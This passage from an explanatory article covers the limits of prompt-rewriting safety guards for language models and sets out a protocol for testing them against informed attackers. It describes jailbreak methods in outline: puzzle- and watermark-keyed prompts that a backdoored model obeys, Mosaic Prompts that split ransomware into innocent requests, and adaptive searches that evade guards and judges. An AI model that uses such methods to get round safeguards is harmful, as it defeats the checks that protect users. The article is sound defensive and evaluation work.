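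3. The target model works backwards from the words to the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

A filter that runs much faster than the target can't solve the puzzle in time. If time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe, the filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. It has to either let the attack through or block innocent users too.

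The proof shows that such a target model can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model they construct is contrived. The attack would probably fail against a rewriting guard, because the target recovers the hidden numbers from the exact words, which a paraphrase would change.

### What the proof covers when a filter rewrites

A second theorem covers filters that modify prompts. It replaces the puzzle with a watermark, a hidden pattern in a text that only someone with a secret key can detect. Suppose the watermark survives every edit in some set *E*. The attacker and the target model share the key, but the guard's developers don't have it. The attacker sends innocent-looking prompts with the watermark, and the target gives a harmful answer whenever it detects the watermark.

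If the guard makes only edits from *E*, the watermark survives and the attack works. The guard can still block prompts, but it can't distinguish watermarked prompts from innocent ones. In terms of the earlier condition, *A* contains every watermarked text, and no edit in *E* takes one out of *A*. The situation is the same for an attack that works in any wording.

The theorem needs stronger assumptions than the first one:

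- **A durable watermark.** Ball and colleagues write that no current watermark withstands all edits. The theorem applies to a paraphraser only if some undetectable watermark survives its paraphrasing.
- **A shared secret.** The target has to know the attacker's key. This could describe a model that someone has deliberately sabotaged, and Glukhov and colleagues suggest that an attacker might plant a key in a model's training data. An ordinary jailbreaker has no such arrangement.
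- **Limited edits.** A guard that removes the user's purpose, or reduces the prompt to an approved template, may make changes outside *E*.

The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee for guards that make only these edits, whatever model they protect. It doesn't predict how often attacks will succeed against a particular guard and model.

A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments with two small classifiers and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard let through 34% of the plain prompts and 88% of those encoded with a simple letter-shifting cipher. For ShieldGemma, the share rose from 79% to 92%. The difference in ability matters in practice because the larger target model can often decode text that the small filter can't read.

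These classifiers don't rewrite prompts, so the figures don't show how well a rewriting guard would work. A paraphraser that can't read a cipher might copy it and let the attack through. It might instead garble the cipher, which would stop the attack but also ruin a legitimate request to decode something. The paper concludes that developers must spend at least as much computation on safety as on capability. However, the theorem shows only that a much weaker filter fails for some possible model, not that every real model needs a filter as large as itself.

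*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves a related limit for sanitizers. A language model represents instructions and data in the same way, and no mechanism that works only within that shared representation can guarantee that planted text won't take control. The paper still recommends combining several imperfect defenses, which can include a sanitizer, and limiting what an agent can do if they fail.

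### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

A guard could meet the condition for every prompt and still fail to prevent harm. Glukhov and colleagues describe attacks called Mosaic Prompts, in which a user splits a forbidden task into permitted parts, asks for each in a separate conversation, and combines the answers. Their example is ransomware, which locks a victim's files for ransom. Many of its functions also appear in ordinary software, so a guard that sees one request at a time has no basis for changing it.

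In the most extreme version, the model may give only two answers. The attacker uses one for 0 and the other for 1, then asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 queries.

This extreme version assumes that the model can follow the encoding instructions exactly and that nothing stops those instructions from reaching it. A rewriting guard works on the input, so it might remove them. Glukhov and colleagues say their impossibility proof covers filtering outputs, not inputs. They also argue that no program can always determine what another program will do, so a filter can't judge every piece of code in a prompt. But they acknowledge that this result strictly applies only to idealized computers with unlimited memory.

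Ordinary Mosaic Prompts have practical limits too. The attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the answers, and may already need much of the knowledge the guard is protecting. For instance, someone who asks for a text letter by letter learns nothing new. A guard that remembers a user's earlier requests might notice the pattern, though using separate accounts would make this harder. Glukhov and colleagues recommend standard security measures that don't depend on judging each prompt correctly, such as monitoring users and restricting what models and tools can access.

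## How to test a rewriting guard against an informed attacker

A rewriting guard works only if no prompt an attacker can send becomes an attack after rewriting. Nobody can try every prompt, so testers search for one that gets through, and the result depends on how well they search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searching deliberately may do far better.

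Their 2019 paper includes a long checklist for testing image defenses. They call it "neither necessary nor sufficient", since a useless defense could satisfy every item. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, have since published advice on testing language models and their safeguards. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document that an international network of government AI institutes completed in July 2026, excludes adversarial tests of safeguards from its scope. A tester therefore has to combine the older advice with what attackers have learned about paraphrasers and sanitizers.

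### State the claim and the attacker's knowledge

The test starts with a written claim that an attack could refute. Carlini and colleagues say the claim should specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, because without them it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) likewise recommends that developers turn a usage policy into a specific requirement and name the attackers it covers.

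For a sanitizer, the claim might be that an attacker will get the assistant to forward private messages in at most 2% of new conversations. It would assume an outsider who can send one email, knows the sanitizer's design and can make 1,000 practice attempts. Every condition matters. For example, allowing only ten practice attempts would probably lower the success rate, and counting the practice conversations in the final result would probably raise it.

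An attacker may know the guard's rewriting instructions, have the rewriting model's parameters, or see the rewritten text. The main test should give the attacker all three and withhold only the fresh random choices the guard makes for each prompt. A developer who expects to keep the parameters secret can add a second test in which the attacker lacks them.

The tester then has to judge the guard against the conditions its developer stated. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack outside those conditions can be useful research but doesn't break the defense. If a developer claims protection only against planted text, a successful attack using an altered picture doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the claim is too narrow for the product.

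### Score what the whole system does

The attacker wants the target model to give a harmful answer or take a harmful action. The tester should therefore count an attack as successful only when the complete system produces that result, not when the attack gets past a single component.

A test from November 2026 shows how much this matters. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that detects jailbreaks without rewriting anything. (This is not the team that studied paraphrased search queries.) The guard first compares a prompt with about 2,400 stored prompts, mostly known jailbreaks. If none is similar enough, it compares the prompt with summaries of 30 papers on jailbreak methods. A separate component checks the target's answer.

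The researchers tested an attacker who adapts to the first check. They had GPT-4o mini replace words with synonyms in each of 1,440 jailbreak prompts for up to 20 rounds, stopping when the prompt no longer looked similar to the stored ones.

| Result | Original prompts | Prompts reworded to pass the first check |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first check | Not given | 16.1% |
| Passed all checks on the prompt | 6.9% | 3.3% |
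| Jailbroke the target model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

A tester who looked only at the first check would report that 16.1% of adapted attacks got through. The final figure of 1.4% is the right thing to measure, but it is also a poor estimate of what an informed attacker could do, because this attacker optimized for one check and ignored the other checks and the target model. Chang and colleagues suggest that the new wording may have removed some of what made the jailbreaks effective.

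An informed attacker could also have sent the original prompts, which succeeded 4.9% of the time. Trying both versions would give a success rate between 4.9% and 6.3%, depending on how many requests worked in both. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting attacks together like this, so that a test case is broken if any attack breaks it. Suppose one attack breaks cases 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks cases 21 to 50. Each has a success rate of 30%, but an attacker who uses both breaks 50% of the cases.

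In a second test, Chang and colleagues added text to the jailbreaks to try to make the guard answer "uncertain". They found that this didn't work reliably, but the share of jailbreaks that the input checks missed rose from 6.9% to 14.1% with the most elaborate version. The researchers think the additions merely obscured the original jailbreak. That could still help an attacker if the target model complied, but they don't report how often it did.

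### Search through the guard

The tester should next run the attack search on the guarded system, sending every draft through the real guard and scoring the target's response. A search on the target alone finds texts that would work if they arrived unchanged, but the guard is supposed to rewrite them first.

CAISI tested how much more often an attack succeeds when it is built for a specific model, though the model had no rewriting guard. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model on one set of user tasks and tried them on another, where the best attack succeeded 81% of the time. Its success was therefore not limited to the tasks used to develop it.

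The tester can use any information that helps the search, including the rewritten text. If a sanitizer deletes a planted command, for example, the tester can look up how confident the sanitizer's model was about each word and reword the command to lower that confidence. These signals should guide only the search, and the final score still depends on what the agent does.

Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that the search itself works:

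- Double the budget. If the success rate rises, the search had not finished.
- Use attacks that differ in kind, since several versions of the same method tend to fail together.
- Try any new attack on a defense that others have already broken. For a rewriting guard, a plain paraphraser would do. An attack that fails there too is probably faulty.

### Average over random rewrites

Many guards rewrite the same prompt differently each time, so one attempt is weak evidence of how well a draft works. Suppose draft A succeeds on its first try and draft B fails, but over ten tries A succeeds twice and B six times. A search that tried each draft once would have kept A, even though B succeeds more often.

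The tester can instead score a draft *x* by its average over *k* rewrites:

*S*(*x*) = (1/*k*) · Σᵢ *s*(*M*(*Rᵢ*(*x*)))

*Rᵢ* is the guard with its *i*-th set of random choices, and *s* scores the target's response. This uses the idea behind EOT but needs no gradient.

The winning draft then needs a new test on fresh rewrites, because picking the best of many drafts favors lucky ones. If 100 drafts each work 10% of the time and the tester tries each one five times, there is a 58% chance that at least one will succeed three or more times and so seem to work at least 60% of the time.

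Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack with the random choices fixed. If it still fails, the attack itself is probably flawed, since randomness can no longer be what stops it. Once the attack succeeds, the tester can gradually restore the randomness to see how much protection it adds.

### Try attacks made without the guard

Every test should include attacks prepared on the undefended model, because they need little extra work and sometimes do better than ones adapted to the guard, as they did against Gemini's paraphraser.

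Carlini and colleagues advise preparing transfer attacks on a model as similar as possible to the defended one, or on several models at once. For a rewriting guard, the tester can prepare them on the target model without the guard, the target model behind a different paraphraser, and another model behind a copy of the guard.

Attacks that beat robust models may be the most likely to work on other models too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but the reverse did not hold.

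### Test the rewriter and the target separately

A guard can look effective because the target model already resists most attacks. If attacks succeed 10% of the time against the target alone and 9% with the guard, the guarded system stops 91% of attacks, but the guard accounts for only one percentage point of that. Every result for a guarded system therefore needs a matching result for the target alone, using an attack optimized against the unguarded target.

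A tester can put the rewriter in front of a model with little safety training. If harmful requests still get harmful answers, the rewriter is leaving their harmful purpose intact, and the defense depends on the target model refusing. In 2023, paraphrasing prompts before they reached Alpaca gave this result.

Guards with several functions need tests that separate the effect of each one. IntentionReasoner rewrites some prompts and refuses others, so a tester could turn off the rewriting and keep the refusals. If the attack success rate hardly changed, the rewriting would add complexity but little security.

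Multiplying the separate failure rates of the rewriter and the target can understate how often an informed attacker succeeds. Suppose the rewriter fails to clean 20% of attacks, and the target fails on 20% of the attacks it receives. If the two failures were unrelated, 4% of attacks would succeed. But an informed attacker looks for texts that defeat both, so as many as 20% could succeed.

Some safeguards are still easier to test separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of account bans, which would keep interrupting the people testing the other safeguards. The paper lets those testers continue but adds a time penalty for each ban. A second team measures how long it takes to get around a ban.

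### Add people, pictures and longer conversations

Human testers can find kinds of attack that a program never tries, and in the contest with 13 models they beat every model at least once. Clymer and colleagues say testers should be more skilled on average than the attackers the developer expects, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard. Testers of a rewriting guard should also get its code, a plain explanation of how it works, and the rewritten version of each attempt. Any new method they find can be used as a starting point for the automated search.

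Testing a vision-language model requires a search that varies the picture and the text together. Testing altered pictures and jailbreak text separately would miss attacks that need both. One practical method is to adjust the picture with the text fixed, then reword the text with the new picture fixed, and repeat. The tester should include pictures that contain writing and picture-text pairs that are harmful only in combination.

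The search also has to cover every route through the guard. ECSO, for example, uses a caption only if the model judges its own first answer harmful, so the search should reward pictures that both produce a harmful answer and make the model judge that answer safe.

Testing single prompts can also miss attacks that develop over a conversation. Rando and colleagues list multi-turn conversations among the successful methods that are hard to optimize automatically. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attacks that, like Mosaic Prompts, split a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. The tester should let the attacker read each answer before writing the next message, and should judge the conversation as a whole.

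Developers also have to decide whether the conversation history contains the user's original messages or the rewritten ones. If it contains the originals, text that the guard removed in the first turn may reach the target model in the second. A test should handle conversation history the same way the product does.

### What no successes in 200 attempts can show

Suppose a tester settles on an attack, tries it 200 times on new cases and never succeeds. The success rate may be zero, or it may just be low. If every attempt has the same probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of 200 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

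(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The tester can therefore rule out success rates above about 1.5% per attempt, with the usual 95% confidence. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) But 1.5% is not a small risk if the attacker can keep trying. The probability of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78

So even if no attempt succeeds in a test, an attacker might still usually get through within 100 tries. To show that an attacker with 100 tries gets through at most 5% of the time, the tester would need to show that each attempt has at most about a 0.05% chance of success, which takes roughly 5,840 attempts without a success.

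The two assumptions often fail for real attempts. An average success rate of 1.5% could mean that every request has a 1.5% chance on each try, so repeating a request helps the attacker a great deal. It could also mean that 1.5% of requests always work and the rest never do. Repeating a request is then useless, but an attacker who finds one that works will succeed with it every time.

CAISI's experiments show that the chance of a successful attack differs between cases. CAISI tried five kinds of malicious task, which succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each and 80% with 25 attempts. If every case had an independent 57% chance on each attempt, at least one success in 25 would have been almost certain. Repeated attempts therefore help, but less than the average would suggest. CAISI also recommends reporting each kind of task separately, since sending a harmless email is much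 less serious than running a malicious program.

The assumptions can also fail within the test. Suppose the tester makes 200 attempts by running 20 requests through ten rewrites each. In the worst case, all ten rewrites of a request succeed or fail together, so the tester has only 20 independent results and the upper bound rises from 1.5% to about 14%.

The drafts in an adaptive search are not independent, because each one builds on earlier ones. The formula therefore applies only after the tester has stopped changing the attack and is trying it on new cases.

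Even then, the bound covers only the attacks in the sample. If 200 nonsense strings fail against a paraphraser, the tester learns something about strings made in the same way but almost nothing about fluent attacks such as TAP, and testing more of those strings would not change that. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rely on unstated assumptions or misjudge uncertainty, and a statistical bound reported without a description of the attacks would do both.

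### Measure success against budget

Plotting an attack's success rate against the number of queries shows how quickly the attack works, which a single success rate does not. It also shows whether success was still rising when the tester stopped. Suppose attacks on one guard succeed 5% of the time after ten queries and 60% after 1,000, while attacks on another succeed 15% of the time after ten queries and 20% after 1,000. The first guard is better against a casual user but much worse against a persistent attacker.

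The budget should include every query used to develop the attack and any computation on the attacker's own machines. For human testers, time is a better measure. Clymer and colleagues plot a curve for each person, showing the number of harmful requests fulfilled against hours spent.

### Check whether the harmful answer is any use

A jailbreak can get past a guard and still produce a poor answer. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss of quality in the title of their paper, *The Jailbreak Tax*. Few researchers can safely check whether instructions for a weapon would work, so the team trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as math problems. They then jailbroke the models and graded the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals on math, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

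More capable models lose much less performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while Opus 4.6, using its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7%. The loss was greater on questions that need reasoning than on those that need only recall. A preliminary experiment with a longer task that required taking actions found an average loss of 40%. The researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

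A rewriting guard might make the target's answers less accurate than the jailbreak alone does, because the target answers an altered question. The tester can measure this by applying the jailbreak to harmless questions with and without the guard. If the model normally answers 80% correctly, 72% with the jailbreak and 40% with both, the jailbreak lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points and the guard lowers it by another 32. But an attacker can search for wording that keeps the answers accurate, so the search should reward useful answers, not just the absence of a refusal.

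Clymer and colleagues grade each harmful answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unguarded model would give. These grades are more informative than a yes-or-no count when a guard makes answers vaguer.

### Check the judge

Rando and colleagues point out that many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. If a rewriting guard turns a dangerous request into a safe one, such a judge would count the safe answer as a failure of the guard. A judge can also miss a harmful answer, especially if the attack works on the judge too.

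Small error rates matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed, the judge recognizes 90% of those, and it wrongly flags 3% of the failures. The measured rate is

0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.03 ≈ 4.7%

More than half of the reported successes are mistakes. If a guard reduced the true rate to zero, the judge would still report 3%.

People should therefore check every reported success, if there are few enough, and a random sample of reported failures. Checking the failures matters more for security because it finds successful attacks that the judge missed. The judge should also be a different model from any that the guard uses.

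Rewriting can also distort the judge's ratings. A judge given only the rewritten prompt may rate an answer as helpful and safe without access to what the user asked, so it needs the original request in plain form.

### Test legitimate and borderline requests

Utility tests should use the same guard settings as the security tests. Otherwise, a developer could report security results from a strict version of the guard and utility results from a lenient one.

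Chang and colleagues tested their guard on 1,000 harmless prompts and found that it wrongly flagged 1.6%. Because attacks are usually rare, even this rate can produce far more false alarms than blocked attacks. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 are jailbreaks, the guard would flag about 16,000 legitimate prompts to stop at most 100 attacks. Carlini and colleagues note that if attacks are unlikely and mistakes on them do little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be unacceptable.

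Most of those 1,000 prompts were also easy cases, such as a request to compare energy sources. Testing a guard that judges intent requires harder ones, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose or a novelist's question about poison. A useful test set pairs each legitimate request with a harmful one on the same subject, so that the guard can't score well by treating the whole subject as dangerous.

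A rewriting guard can also do damage without refusing anything, for example by changing a number or dropping an important condition from a question. The tester should compare the answer with the original request, and include prompts in which exact wording matters, such as code, contracts and quotations. For an agent, the best measure is how many tasks it completes, both with and without an attack. If the guard has an adjustable threshold, the developer should report security and utility at several settings.

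### Is full knowledge realistic?

Most attackers know much less than the tester in this protocol. Someone who plants a command in a web page may not know which assistant will read it, let alone how its sanitizer works. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* that researchers should prioritize realistic attackers and clear product requirements. A guard that stops ordinary attackers prevents harm, and a test that gives the attacker full knowledge can't measure how much.

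But attackers often don't need full knowledge. The attacks CAISI developed for one simulated workplace also worked in three other settings, including banking and travel. PAIR and TAP beat paraphrasers without access to the paraphrasers' parameters. One person who works out how a guard behaves can also publish a method that thousands of others copy.

Developers should test a guard against both attackers with limited knowledge of it and attackers with full knowledge. The limited-knowledge test estimates how much protection the guard gives while its secrets last, and the full-knowledge test estimates how much remains if they leak. A large gap between the results means that the guard depends on secrecy, and the developer should say so. If only one test is possible, it should be the full-knowledge test, because a guard that survives a strong attack of this kind should also resist less informed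 attackers. Passing the limited-knowledge test doesn't show that a guard would resist a fully informed attacker.

### Claiming only that attacks cost more

Some guards fail the full-knowledge test but still slow attacks, which can make them worth having. Computer Weekly reports that AISI's testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they tested, but the time they needed to find a jailbreak that works across many requests rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

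A developer in this position can claim that the guard makes attacks take more effort, provided they specify for whom and compared with what. For example, they could report that skilled testers who knew the design needed a median of six hours to get a first harmful answer, compared with 40 minutes without the guard. Calling the guard "robust" on that evidence would be misleading.

The first success can also take much more effort than later ones. If an attacker spends six hours finding a method and then one minute on each of the next 50 requests, the average is about eight minutes per request, but anyone who copies the method needs only one minute. The developer should therefore report the effort required for later successes too.

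Whether the extra effort deters an attacker depends on what the attacker gains. Clymer and colleagues estimate how much time a model would save someone attempting serious harm, how much of that saving the safeguards cancel, and how long such people are willing to keep trying. If getting past the guard takes more time than the model's answers save, the model gives the attacker little advantage. These estimates rely heavily on expert judgment, but they at least connect a test result to a risk.

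A claim about how much effort an attack takes also goes out of date. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (May 2025), AISI expects new evasion methods to appear and more people to try them after a model's release. Clymer and colleagues propose that testers keep attacking the system after launch, and that the developer strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimated risk passes a set limit.

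### What to report

Other researchers need enough detail to repeat the test. Rebuilding the defenses for *Obfuscated Gradients* took five times as long as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues, who ask designers to release code that runs the whole defense with one command. Companies also update commercial models without notice, as Rando and colleagues point out, so testers need to report the date and model version with each result. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organization GovAI, recommends separate results for each major way a developer offers a model, because the safeguards may differ.

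Publishing working attacks could help real attackers. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for evaluators to explain their aims and methods openly but withhold sensitive details, such as how jailbreaks work. A developer could follow this by publishing the guard and the test results but sharing the attack texts only with other testers.

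A compact report would include:

- the claim, with the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and any secrets the guard relies on
- the test date, and the versions and settings of the guard and the target
- success rates for the whole system, with the number of cases, counting a case as broken if any attack breaks it
- separate results for full and limited knowledge, and for adapted, carried-over and human attacks
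- success at several budgets, including the queries used to develop each attack
- the number of random rewrites per draft, and the number of tries the attacker gets
- results for the target alone, the rewriter with a weakly trained target, and both together
- results for several turns and, for a VLM, for pictures and text varied together
- an upper bound when no attack succeeds, with its assumptions and the attacks it covers
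- the quality of harmful answers compared with those of the unguarded model
- the judging method, and its error rates on answers that people checked
- refusals, lost details and delays on ordinary and borderline requests
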